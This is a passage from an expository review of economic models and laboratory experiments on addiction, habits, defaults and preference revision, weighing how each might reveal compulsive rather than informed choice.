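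This theory makes regret harder to interpret. Becker and Murphy's addicts can be miserable, because a divorce or a death may have led them to start, but they would be more miserable without the drug. They are following the best plan they have, so they may regret the divorce but should not think that smoking today is a mistake.

### Paying to remove an option

A rational addict would never pay to lose an option, because anyone who keeps to their plans can decline it. Economists call willingness to pay to remove one's own options *demand for commitment*. Alice's instruction to her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food is an example.

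Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of temptation explains why someone might want this. In their model, a person's wellbeing depends on the options they turn down as well as the one they choose:

value of a menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u is how good an option is on reflection and v is how tempting it is. The first maximum picks the option the person chooses, and the second picks the most tempting option on the menu. Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only the salad is worth 5. If both are available, the diner still picks the salad, because its u + v is 5 and the burger's is 4, but having to resist the burger lowers the menu's value by 2, to 3. The diner should therefore be willing to give up to 2 units of value to have the burger taken off the menu. An observer who recorded only meals would see the diner choose salad but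 could not tell that the burger was tempting.

Learners should not pay to remove options either, and might pay to keep them, since an untried option could turn out well. Willingness to pay to remove options is therefore a useful sign that someone expects to choose against their own judgement. However, many people who choose against their own judgement may not expect to.

A model of *present bias* shows why. A present-biased person values outcomes as

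U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where β is less than 1 and shrinks everything that is not immediate. Suppose β is ½, δ is 1, and quitting smoking costs 10 on the day and brings benefits worth 15 afterwards. Quitting today is worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5. Quitting tomorrow, as seen from today, is worth ½ × (−10 + 15), or +2.5. The smoker therefore decides to quit tomorrow, and tomorrow makes the same calculation again.

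If the smoker understands this, they should pay up to 2.5 for a clinic that would force them to quit tomorrow. If they don't, they will pay nothing, because they expect to quit tomorrow anyway. A contented smoker, for whom the benefits of quitting are worth only 8, will also keep smoking and pay nothing. But the smoker who doesn't understand keeps planning to quit, and the contented smoker doesn't.

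Piccoli and Tiezzi found no present bias among Russian smokers. They also argue formally that people who are unaware of their present bias solve the same kind of problem as people without it, since both choose the plan that looks best and expect to follow it.

Paying for a commitment device can be much stronger evidence of compulsion than not paying is against it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20% of people with a compulsion would pay for one and 2% of everyone else would. Paying then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of compulsion. Not paying has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.8, which is very weak evidence against it. People may also refuse a device because they doubt it would work or want to stay flexible in case their circumstances change.

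### Choices triggered by cues

In the models of temptation and present bias, people still choose what they most want at the moment of choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a person in a "cold" mode considers all the options and consequences, including the effect of using now on the risk of using later. But cues associated with past use, such as a smell or a street corner, can put the person in a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences are. Past use makes this more likely. A simple version is

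chance of using = h + (1 − h)q,

where h is the chance of entering the hot mode and q is the chance of choosing the drug when cold.

For an addict who sincerely wants to stop, q is zero and the chance of using is h. If h stayed at 5% a day, that addict would have only about a 6% chance of getting through eight weeks without using, even if they never changed their mind. Smokers show at least a roughly similar pattern. In 2000, according to figures that Bernheim and Rangel cite, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% lasted more than three months.

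The model predicts that the way information is presented strongly affects choices. A recovering addict who is reminded of consequences they already know about is less likely to use, at least for a while. This would be odd if addicts always weighed everything they knew. The model is also consistent with people calling their own drug use a mistake, as some addicts do even while taking the drug.

In this model, people should want commitment only if they know that cues affect them. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that people do know this in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, the published version of the theory, and addicts do check into clinics or take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol highly unpleasant. In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) hold that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake, so not all use is compulsive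 and the same person's record may contain both kinds.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of *incentive sensitisation* offers a psychological explanation of why cues are so powerful. They argue that repeated use of some drugs makes the brain's system for wanting more and more sensitive, while the pleasure stays the same or declines. They set out the theory mainly in words, but a crude version in symbols is

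W = L + kC,

where W is wanting, L is liking, C is the strength of the cues present and k is the person's sensitivity to them. Use increases k, and abstinence does little to reduce it.

Suppose that over several years of use, L falls from 6 to 2 and k rises from 0 to 8. The addict's wanting is then 2 with no cue present, below the beginner's 6, but 10 with a cue of strength 1. After a year in a clinic far from home, these figures may be much the same. An abstinence test in the clinic would suggest that the craving had gone, although the same test outside the addict's old bar would suggest that it had never faded. Observers should therefore test for this kind of compulsion with the cues present.

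Becker and Murphy use the Vietnam veterans to show that temporary stress can make people addicted, and the end of that stress would explain why most of them stopped taking drugs. Bernheim and Rangel suggest instead that veterans relapsed less than other young male addicts because, once home, they met few of the cues they had associated with drugs. Both explanations fit the data, but they predict different results if a veteran who has been clean for years meets the old cues again. In the basic habit-stock model this should make no difference, since cues don't add to the stock, while in Bernheim and Rangel's account it could bring on a strong craving.

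Pleasure ratings should also help, but ratings of how much addicts enjoy the drug are not enough to separate the theories. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the habit-stock theories conflict with the fact that addicts often keep using a drug as the high weakens. But Becker and Murphy's addict also gets less satisfaction from a given dose as the stock grows. In their theory, the addict's use depends on how much better he feels with the dose than without it, and that difference can grow while both feelings get worse. A researcher would therefore also need to ask addicts how they feel when they go without. If the dose made little difference to how they felt and they still craved it, that would be good evidence that wanting the drug no longer depended on liking it.

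### Going round in circles

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's theorem in *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* rules out circles of apparent improvements when preferences lean towards the status quo. What a circle would reveal depends on his exact definition of such preferences. Write Pₓ for the preferences of someone who has grown used to x. Their preferences are adaptive in his sense if, for any two options,

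y Pₓ x implies y P_y x.

In words, a person who is used to x but would rather have y will still prefer y to x once they are used to y.

A circle between two options directly contradicts the definition. His example is a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. Both deals seemed good at the time, but together they left him with a similar piano and €200 less.

A cycle through three options is less informative. Suppose a person used to phone contract A ranks three contracts B, A, C, from best to worst. Once used to B, they rank them C, B, A, and once used to C, they rank them A, C, B. They will move from A to B to C and back to A, yet every pair of contracts satisfies the definition. The theorem's conditions rule out such cases, but they suit goods whose quantities can vary smoothly, and a choice between three contracts doesn't meet them.

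Even a two-step circle may be harmless. Someone may eat fish on Monday, meat on Tuesday and fish on Wednesday because they like variety, which is why von Weizsäcker compares longer periods rather than single meals. Learning can also produce a circle, as when a diner leaves a favourite restaurant for a new one, finds it worse and goes back. Von Weizsäcker counts learning from consumption as support for his hypothesis because satisfied customers buy again, but this diner was disappointed, so the return to the old restaurant doesn't fit the hypothesis.

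But the diner should make that circle only once. If someone goes back and forth between the same two options many times while prices, facts and their circumstances stay the same, neither learning nor an ordinary habit explains it well. Cue-triggered relapse, a longing for whatever one lacks, or noise would explain it better. The absence of circles is much less informative, since defaults and the difficulty of switching can also keep people where they are.

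### The predictions compared

The table shows what the simplest form of each model predicts. Models that share a letter within a column make the same prediction, so that column cannot distinguish them. A cell without a letter contains either a prediction that no other model in the column makes or no prediction. The models of cue-triggered mistakes and incentive sensitisation make the same predictions in every column, so an observer would need ratings of pleasure to tell them apart.

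| Model | Want after eight weeks without | Frames and cues | New facts | Regret | Reversals | Pays to remove an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by sampling | Intact (A) | Matter mainly before experience | Matter most to the inexperienced | Only over bad luck (A) | Common early, then rare | No (A) |
| Short-sighted habit | Weaker (B), then rebuilds | No effect (A) | Future harm has no effect | Possible once harm appears | Gradual, following the stock | No (A) |
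| Rational addiction | Weaker (B), then returns or disappears | No effect (A) | Future harm reduces use | Only over bad luck (A) | Only when prices, facts or circumstances change | No (A) |
| Temptation | Intact (A) | No effect (A) unless they change the options | Change judgement but not the pull (A) | Wishes the option were not there | Plans may fail when the option is present | Yes (B) |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Quiet until a cue appears (C) | Strong effect of cues (B) | Change judgement but not the pull (A) | Calls own use a mistake (B) | Repeated relapse after cues (A) | Yes, if aware of the problem (B) |
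| Incentive sensitisation | Quiet until a cue appears (C) | Strong effect of cues (B) | Change judgement but not the pull (A) | Calls own use a mistake (B) | Repeated relapse after cues (A) | Yes, if aware of the problem (B) |
| Leaning towards the status quo | Weaker (B) | The default has an advantage | No prediction | Little, as people come to prefer what they have | None between two options | No prediction |

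## Laboratory tests for compulsive choice

Experimenters can test whether a person or animal chooses something for its result by making the result less desirable and seeing whether they keep choosing it. This has been done with rats since the early 1980s, and more recently with people. Other experimenters make the choice painful or offer an alternative. In each case, they look for persistence that makes no sense given what the animal or person should now want. But the animal or person often has a sensible reason to persist that the experimenter didn't think of.

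### Spoiling the reward, or breaking the link to it

In an *outcome devaluation* test, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The test withholds pellets because, if they still arrived, the rat could taste one, dislike it and learn on the spot to stop pressing. Without them, the change in the pellets' value can reduce pressing only if the rat already knows that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants any. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it drops in this test and a *habit* if it continues. This sense of "habit" is narrower than the habit-stock model's because the action no longer depends on desire, as when a driver turns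 towards the office on a Saturday.

Anthony Dickinson and colleagues first showed that the amount of training matters. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that moderately trained rats press less for the spoiled food than for food they still want, while rats with much more training keep pressing for it.

*Contingency degradation* leaves the reward as attractive as ever but breaks the link between the action and the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measure the link as

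ΔP = P(reward, given a press) − P(reward, given no press).

During training, pressing a key had a 0.6 chance of producing a reward in any given second and not pressing had none, so ΔP, the difference between the two chances, was 0.6. In the test, pressing still had a 0.6 chance but not pressing had a 0.9 chance, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second would expect about 72 rewards and someone who never pressed would expect about 108. A goal-directed person should therefore stop pressing, while someone acting out of habit should continue.

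This test works only if ΔP falls below zero. If ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing has no drawback, the best policy is still to press all the time. Molinero and colleagues point out that some earlier evidence of excessive habits in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder came mainly from blocks in which ΔP fell but stayed positive.

### Trying to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a human version of the rat result. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, some for one day and some for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing.

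De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that more training makes people less flexible. They calculated that 16 participants would be enough to detect an effect as large as Tricomi's, and they used at least 43 each time. For the two snack experiments, which copied Tricomi's procedure, the table shows how much more pressing fell for the unwanted snack than for the other one. If training produces habits, this difference should shrink with more training.

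| What people worked for | People | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks to the wrists | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Responses fell 74% for a disconnected wrist and 2% for the other, with no clear effect of training |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Responses fell 79% for a disconnected ear and not at all for the other, with no clear effect of training |
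| Fictitious coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | People responded mainly for coins that still had value, with no effect of training |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Gap of 0.66 presses a second after one day and 0.84 after three |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Gap of 1.41 presses a second after one day and 1.39 after three |

The noise experiment came closest to finding an effect, but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least.

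Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most people in both of their groups kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack, and the teams suggested that a single day of training had already created habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is sick of M&Ms at noon may want some at four o'clock, and participants didn't have to eat their winnings immediately.

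Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money instead of food and told 107 participants that one of the outcomes would now lose them money. About two thirds fell into a group that changed its behaviour sharply. This group included 77% of the people trained for three days but only 56% of those trained for one day, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. When they reanalysed the two snack studies, people whose liking for the spoiled snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least. The correlations were only about 0.2 and 0.3, so lingering appetite may not be the whole explanation.

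Contingency degradation has done no better at detecting habits. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, who practised one response four times as much as another over three days. In the largest experiment, students pressed in about 91% of the available seconds during training. Once pressing became counterproductive, that fell to 38% for the less practised response and 40% for the more practised one. The students who persisted also tended to be those who still believed that pressing helped, which points to a mistaken belief rather than a habit.

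Three days in a laboratory is far shorter than twenty years of smoking. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 for some people. So these results are better evidence that the procedures are bad at creating habits than that people don't have them.

Some evidence also suggests that habits form within days but show only when people are rushed. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 57 people for six days to give the correct response to each of four pictures. The correct responses to two of the pictures then changed for 28 of them. This group often gave the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, but these errors fell by about 28 percentage points when they had more than a second.

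The other 29 took a devaluation test, in which they had to withhold their response if it led to an outcome that had lost its value. They did this about 83% of the time even when they had the least time to prepare. More time didn't reduce their raw number of slips, although a measure that corrected for their general readiness to press improved slightly. By the end of training, participants had also partly forgotten which picture led to which outcome. Their scores on a memory test fell from 93% to 79%, and those who remembered less seemed to slip more.

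A habit that controls behaviour only in the first half second could explain why someone lights a cigarette without noticing, but not why someone drives across town to buy cocaine.

### Making the choice hurt

Punishment tests measure whether an animal will keep seeking a drug when doing so causes pain. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes experiments in which 20% of rats kept responding for cocaine despite mild foot shocks after 100 days of taking it, but not after 40. In another design, seeking cocaine led unpredictably to a chance to take it on half the trials and to a shock on the rest. After a brief history of cocaine use, every rat stopped seeking it. In a more recent experiment, *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* classed 18% of rats as highly compulsive, 41%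 as intermediate and 41% as low.

These figures are very similar to each other and close to common estimates of the share of human cocaine users who become addicted. But they depend on the cutoff for resistance and the strength of the shocks. Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023), in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, call a rat resistant if it completes at least 65% of its usual trials. For alcohol, *Hypodopaminergic state of the nigrostriatal pathway drives compulsive alcohol use* sets the cutoff at 70% of usual performance and uses weaker shocks. A rat that kept up 67% of its usual rate would count as resistant under only the first cutoff.

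Jones and colleagues also checked whether the rats that resist punishment are the ones with habits. They gave the same rats devaluation tests before and after four days of shocks, reducing the value of the cocaine reward by infusing enough beforehand to satisfy the rat. Habits before the shocks did not predict which rats would resist. Habits afterwards correlated with resistance, at 0.43 in females and 0.35 in males, though the male correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The higher correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation between rats, and some resistant rats were clearly goal-directed. The timing suggests that resistance depends on whether a rat can drop a habit once it brings shocks, rather than on whether it has one.

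Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment with food. On the last day of shocks, male rats kept up 79% of their usual rate for food, compared with 58% for cocaine, and females kept up 59%, compared with 52%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in some details. The rats in the food experiment were mildly hungry, and few people would call a hungry animal's eating compulsive because it puts up with a shock to get food. One would expect anyone who wants something badly enough to persist through pain.

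### Offering something else

Most punishment experiments offer the rat only one reward. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* reports the neuroscientist Serge Ahmed's argument that such experiments may be a poor model of a disorder that affects how people choose between rewards.

Ahmed's group tested this by letting rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*). Each day the rats sampled both, then chose between them eight times. Nearly all of them (94%) preferred the saccharin, and multiplying the cocaine dose by six made no difference. Eleven of the rats had previously had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake had more than tripled. After ten days of choosing, none of these eleven preferred cocaine.

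Social contact can have the same effect. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats with a history of taking cocaine always chose time with another rat over the drug, unless the experimenters delayed the meeting a long time or paired it with punishment.

These preferences depend on how the choice is set up. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* notes that changing the price or size of the rewards, or delaying the non-drug reward, can shift rats' preference back towards the drug. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an early experiment with monkeys that had the opposite result to Ahmed's. The monkeys could get food only by choosing it over cocaine. They chose cocaine almost every time for eight days and lost 6–10% of their body weight.

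People who use cocaine often choose money instead, if there is enough of it. In *development of a translational model to screen medications*, eight people with cocaine use disorder could work for intravenous cocaine or for one cent, one dollar or three dollars. How they divided their effort depended on both the dose and the amount of money. *Choosing Money over Drugs* cites evidence that users take less cocaine when they can have shopping vouchers instead, and less still when they can have money. *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012) found that people also chose cocaine less often when the alternative took less work to earn than the drug.

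Treatment programmes use the same idea. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* reports that, in several studies, programmes combining counselling with vouchers for drug-free urine samples did better than standard treatment.

Choosing money over a drug is harder to interpret as evidence of control, because the person can use the money to buy more of the drug later. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes studies in which people chose fewer cigarettes, less coffee or less of the opioid hydromorphone when they expected to get the same substance free afterwards. Rats and monkeys did not adjust in this way. A person who takes three dollars instead of cocaine in the morning may be planning to use cocaine that evening. That choice shows some control over when they use cocaine, but not that they could go without it.

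### Compulsion, distress or poor alternatives

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins interpret persistence despite harm as compulsion. In their account, which *Beyond the brain circuit* summarises, drug use starts as a goal-directed action, turns into a habit and then becomes compulsive, as control shifts between brain regions. *Impulsivity-Compulsivity Axis* credits Christian Lüscher and colleagues with updating the account through experiments that stimulate neurons with light.

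Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, explains that on this theory a habit would ignore a drop in the reward's value only until the animal experiences the spoiled reward, whereas a compulsion would continue even after that. The standard devaluation test cannot detect this difference because it never delivers the reward. To find a compulsion, an experimenter would also need to let the animal have the spoiled reward and see whether it kept responding.

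Hogarth rejects this theory as the main explanation of addiction. He argues that people with addictions seek drugs because they expect a large benefit from them, especially when they feel bad. The psychologist Gene Heyman goes further and treats addiction as ordinary choice among poor alternatives.

Everitt and Robbins can naturally explain why rats keep taking a drug despite shocks only after long use, and why some people keep taking a drug they say has lost its value. Hogarth acknowledges that such reports challenge theories in which the drug's pleasures keep people using it. But the rats might persist because long use has made the drug more valuable to them, and people might keep using a drug they no longer enjoy because it relieves distress.

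Hogarth's theory fits the human evidence better. More severely dependent people will pay more for their drug and choose it more often over other rewards. Smokers who have just smoked their fill or read health warnings immediately choose tobacco less often, even in tests that deliver no tobacco. This would not happen if their choices were purely habitual. Putting smokers in a bad mood makes them choose tobacco more often. In rats, withdrawal from heroin immediately increases heroin seeking. Most human studies have not found that drug users are more prone to habits than other people. Hogarth suspects that the exceptions arose because some participants lost interest in the task and never learned which response produced which reward. Rafei and colleagues' memory results make this explanation more plausible.

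Hogarth's explanation of why some rats keep taking a drug despite shocks is less convincing. He argues that these rats value the drug more, and points out that they will also work harder for it. But effort is a deterrent too, so this finding shows that their persistence isn't specific to shocks without showing what causes it. A very strong craving could also make a rat put up with both.

Heyman's view best fits the experiments with saccharin, company and money, and also the Vietnam veterans who stopped using drugs once they were home. It fits the monkey experiments less well, because food is not a poor alternative for a hungry animal.

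Part of the dispute is about what the word "compulsion" should cover. Heinz and colleagues contrast addiction with obsessive-compulsive disorder, arguing that alcohol gives pleasure while the disorder's rituals relieve anxiety. Ersche (2024) replies in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that they overlook the similarities, since hoarding, for example, can be rewarding too. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) returned to their criticism late the following year in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

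Hogarth is probably right that most drug seeking is goal-directed, but goal-directed behaviour can still be compulsive if the person values stopping more than using. For example, a woman who has resolved to quit drinking may be miserable at midnight, correctly expect a drink to help, and find a shop that is still open. She responds to prices and opening hours, but she may still value being sober more than the drink.

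### What the tests can show about one person

Most of these experiments compare groups, and their results are much less reliable for individuals. In de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment, for example, each person saw the signal for the disconnected wrist only three times during the test. Someone who made one unnecessary response might have had a habit or been distracted.

If a person keeps working for a spoiled reward, this is stronger evidence of compulsion when the experimenter has ruled out simpler explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people with a compulsion would persist in a devaluation test, but so would 20% of other people, because they still want the reward or have forgotten what each response does. Persistence then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of compulsion. If the experimenter first excludes anyone who still likes the reward or fails a memory test,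 and this cuts the 20% to 5% while leaving the 60% unchanged, the ratio rises to 12. Even then, the persistence might be a harmless habit, so the experimenter should also check whether it continues once the person has experienced the spoiled reward.

Refusing to give something up despite punishment or a good alternative is weaker evidence of compulsion, since the mountaineer who climbs again after frostbite might do the same. These tests measure how much someone wants a thing at the time, but not whether the wanting still matches how much they like it or whether they would rather not want it. If someone chooses a dose of cocaine over one dollar but three dollars over the dose, an observer can conclude that it was worth between one and three dollars to them at that moment, but Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could both make those choices.

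We also learn little from the tests about people who pass them. A man might come to love a band only because his flatmates play its music all day. He stops putting on a song when he is tired of it, stays at home if the concert hall is freezing, and sells his ticket if someone offers enough. His love of the band is a clear case of drift, but he would behave the same way if he had come to love it by studying its songs for years.

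## Experiments that vary framing, information and feedback

Tests with shocks and spoiled rewards provide little evidence about drift. Researchers looking for drift more often change how a choice is framed, for example by switching the default, or add something that should affect the choice, such as a relevant fact. Some mislead people about what they chose earlier.

### People who ignore the default

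When a company switches customers from opting in to opting out, many more usually take part, although the options are the same. Some people's choices must therefore depend on how the choice is framed. An observer who saw each person choose under both defaults could rely only on the choices of those who chose the same way twice, but most people face a choice under only one default. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to work out what the people unaffected by the default prefer, even when each person is seen under only one.

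Their method needs four assumptions:

1. The frame does not change which option a person prefers.
2. Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with how they would choose, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. Nobody moves against the frame, for example by choosing A only when B is the default.

Suppose 70% of people choose A when A is the default and 40% choose A when B is. Those who choose A against the default would also choose it with the default's help, so 40% of people always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when A is the default always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the default. Among the consistent choosers,

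share who prefer A = 40 ÷ (40 + 30) = 57%.

These are shares of a population, and they don't always reveal much about one person. Someone who picks A when B is the default must be a consistent chooser. But of the 60% of people who pick B when it is the default, only half would still pick it if A were the default.

The figures also don't show what the default-followers prefer. If they all prefer B, 40% of the whole population prefers A, and if they all prefer A, 70% does. Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing this range with something that weakens the default's influence without changing what people want, such as a simpler form. Suppose that with the simpler form, 58% choose A when A is the default and 46% when B is. Then 46% always choose A and 42% always choose B. The simpler form has made another 18% of people choose consistently, and only a third of them prefer A. People who follow defaults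 may therefore have quite different preferences from people who don't.

The fourth assumption matters less in this example. If 10% of people always rejected the default, the original figures would mean that 30% always choose A, 20% always choose B and 40% follow the default. Among consistent choosers, 60% would then prefer A, rather than 57%.

In a 2018 working-paper version, Goldin and Reck apply the method to an American firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49% joined, and when they had to opt out, 86% stayed in. So the default made no difference to about 63% of employees, and 78% of those preferred to be in the plan. Among the others, an estimated 71% or 56% preferred it, depending on why people are assumed to stick with defaults.

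The third assumption is the weak one for studying compulsion. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that it fails when people make the same mistake under every frame, and an addict may do just that. In one model they discuss, a person overrides a default only if the difference between the options matters more to them than the effort of switching. Suppose switching takes 2 units of effort. A smoker who wants a cigarette 10 units more than a stick of gum will override the default every time. Someone who has tried dozens of teas and likes green tea 1 unit more than black will accept whichever is the default. The smoker therefore chooses consistently across frames, while the tea drinker's well-informed preference looks like a product of the frame.

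Sensitivity to a default mostly measures how strongly someone wants a thing. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends the view that satisfying informed preferences makes people better off, but accepts that requirements of information and consistency do not concern the psychological process by which a preference formed. Fumagalli describes a criterion from Bernheim and Rangel under which one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For an addict who never turns down a drug, taking it would count as unambiguously better than abstaining, unless an observer had separate evidence that the choices rested on a mistake.

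Some frames are more useful than defaults for detecting compulsion. Goldin and Reck also treat timing as a frame. Whatever the default, a smoker might take the cigarette today but choose the gum for next Tuesday. An experimenter should therefore vary dates and cues associated with past use, as well as defaults. However, theorists have shown that under some models of behaviour, even full data on choices would not reveal the preference.

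### Letting people correct themselves

An informed preference should respond to relevant facts, including facts about the person's own inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students. They first asked whether participants wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Under one rule, someone who chooses A from A, B and C should still choose A when C is no longer on offer. About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules from decision theory. About 10% accepted the opposite rules, such as one that switches from A to B when C is removed.

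Participants then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. People who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be chance. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%.

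Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Though participants revised 78% of their violations of the rule about the disappearing option, they revised only 29% of those of a rule against taking a lottery with worse chances throughout.

An online follow-up with 500 people, which tested one of the more complicated rules, had a more worrying result. People who had accepted the standard rule and broken it changed their choices to fit in 31% of cases, the same rate as people who had accepted and broken the opposite rule. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a revision was no evidence that the person was responding to a good rule rather than a bad one. Some participants were probably deferring to whatever was on the screen. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their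 choices as to drop the standard rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and found that people revised towards the standard rule more than towards its opposite for only two of the six rules. They then ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of those two rules, about the disappearing option. On average, participants revised 21% of their violations of the standard rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The likelihood ratio of 3 is useful, but revisions were much rarer than in the original laboratory data.

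Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look good by comparison, so they left the absurd ones out. They also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and used lotteries in which someone might have a reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance. By the standard rule, everyone should take the first. But a single draw settles both lotteries, and one draw in five pays €30 on the second and nothing on the first. Someone who would hate to see that happen might sensibly take the second.

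About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that participants kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. This conflicts with Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings less than it seems to, because Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries to give people a reason to break the rule. It does show that refusing to revise is poor evidence of a badly formed preference. Tiredness can also make people refuse. Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants a dollar for making their own choices instead of using a rule, which led to more conflicts per person. These participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

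Revising a choice on a screen is also much easier than revising a habit. A heavy smoker could accept the rule "never buy cigarettes", sincerely cross out every cigarette purchase in last week's records, and still buy another packet on the way home.

### A weekend of arguments

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Few large experiments come closer to deliberately producing informed changes of view. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 American voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without taking part.

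Over the weekend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. On a few of these, one party shifted by 40 percentage points. The control group's views hardly changed. Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back to their original views, and the effect on their policy views relative to the control group seems to have disappeared.

Informed changes don't always last, so the weekend's changes may have been informed even though they faded. Fishkin and colleagues explain the fading more naturally: people forget what they learned and go back to their usual friends and media. A student who could prove a theorem in June and can't in December did understand it in June. The learning model in which someone discovers a liking for oysters leaves out forgetting, so it makes persistence look like a better test than it is. A taste for oysters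 may need no upkeep, but an opinion about immigration policy depends on arguments that the person has to remember.

The difference in votes did last. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. It is odd that votes differed so much when views on policy no longer did. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged, and that this changed their votes. Participants followed the campaign more closely, for example, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. The two groups remained similar in demographics and party, so selective dropout is an unlikely explanation. But the argument assumes that nothing else affected both engagement and votes. New friendships might have, since each participant spent the whole weekend in the same group of about 13.

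*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on a poll in which 962 people discussed climate policy online in groups of about ten, with software managing the discussion, and another 661 people formed a control group. Participants' views changed on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, participants who thought climate important were much more likely than others to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, the importance people gave to climate made hardly any difference to that preference. The importance of crime, which nobody had discussed, was related to voting in much the same way in both groups.

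Deliberation seems to have connected a choice to a relevant consideration. Such a connection may be a better sign of informed change than persistence, because a craving can last for decades without becoming more connected to what the person thinks is important. It is still an imperfect sign, since a one-sided advertising campaign about climate might create the same connection.

### Persuasion by chatbots

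Researchers can use AI systems to deliver arguments in conversation to thousands of people and check afterwards whether those arguments were true. Most experiments of this kind measure beliefs rather than preferences, but many preferences, such as whether to get vaccinated, depend on beliefs.

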